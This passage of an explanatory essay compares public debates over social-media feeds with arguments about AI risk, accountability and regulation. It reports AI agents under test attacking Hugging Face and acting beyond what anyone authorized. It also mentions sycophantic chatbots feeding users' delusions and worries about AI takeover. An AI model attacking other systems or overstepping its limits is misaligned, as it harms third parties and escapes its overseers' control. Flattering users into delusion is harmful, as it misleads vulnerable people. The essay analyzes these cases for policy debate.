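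In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use social media to show how hard it is to predict a technology's effects on society. They say the same of chatbots, because most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would contribute to delusions, and the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized. They conclude that governments should prepare to respond quickly to surprises instead of trying to prevent every harm. Coons and Blumenthal draw on the same history of social media but want Congress to act before the harm occurs.

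Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. This is true of feeds, since a ranking formula can't affect users until a platform deploys it. It fits AI agents less well. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent counts as deployed once it can reach other people's computers, but then society has fewer chances to intervene than they suggest.

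In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect much faster change reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can make advanced AI safe by controlling it without also aligning it. They also object to calling some risks "speculative" and giving them low priority for that reason. *ai is not normal technology* disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly, pointing out that social media, web search and smartphones all took off within years. That is a fair point about how fast people start using a product, but Narayanan and Kapoor are at least as interested in how long companies and governments take to reorganize around one. The history of social media feeds supports them there, since it took well over a decade for the law to catch up with Facebook.

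### Who is avoiding blame?

AI companies also use the comparison, mostly to say that they are different. OpenAI says it cares less about clicks and time spent than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for." In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Read is unconvinced and agrees with the writer Kelly Hayes that both OpenAI and Meta rely on making people dependent, whether they sell advertisements or subscriptions.

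Houser (2026) argues in *The Other AIs* that the makers of superintelligence are avoiding accountability in old ways, even though superintelligence itself may be a new idea. She borrows the term "accountability sink" from the writer Dan Davies for anything that lets people pass on blame until nobody is held responsible. In her view, talk about what AI might decide to do displaces talk about what companies are choosing to do with it now.

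Houser's main example is the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot." She accepts that the attack demonstrated a dangerous technology, but she blames lax security and thinks OpenAI should have admitted to building a weapon and committing a crime with it. Instead, she says, the company acted as though it had discovered a mysterious creature and needed more resources to contain it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly argues that talk of superintelligence turns practical questions about corporate accountability into abstract ones.

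Other critics suspect a financial motive. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. They also suggest that the government could rely on existing laws. Houser notes that a slowdown could give some companies time to raise revenue before going public. Even if the companies have these motives, their warnings could still be true. Financial motives also don't explain the warnings from Coxon, who gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left to speak out.

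### Shared facts, different conclusions

Much of this disagreement remains even when everyone accepts that Facebook chose a formula, that its researchers found bad side effects, and that the company was slow to act. LeCun and Russell had already drawn opposite lessons from Facebook's changes in 2019. The claims below depend on different things, so a new study could weaken one without affecting the others.

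| Who | Claim | Mainly about | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin | Companies in a race release harmful products | Institutions | Companies without rivals behaving just as badly |
| Blumenthal and Coons | Congress must act sooner than it did on social media | Institutions | Early laws usually aiming at the wrong harm |
| Vendrov and Nixon | Work on feeds is good practice for general AI | Technology | Methods that work on feeds failing on general models |
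| Alexander | Overstating what feeds did could discredit warnings about AI | Technology | Good evidence that feeds did the damage Russell describes |
| Mitchell | Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Priorities | Editors and funders giving both kinds of risk more attention |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Harms persist when nobody is clearly liable for them | Institutions | Clear liability failing to make companies safer |
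| Houser | Companies blame the technology for their own choices | Institutions | Careful companies having the same failures |

The Hugging Face attack has divided people much as Facebook's feed did. People who worry about AI takeover see it as evidence that agents will pursue a goal in ways nobody authorized, while Houser sees a company that was careless with a dangerous product. Both can be true, since a company can be to blame for failing to contain an agent that is itself dangerous. To weigh the two explanations, we would need to know whether companies with much better security have the same trouble. Other major AI companies have had similar incidents, so one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. But the whole industry could still be careless, and competition would give companies a reason to be.
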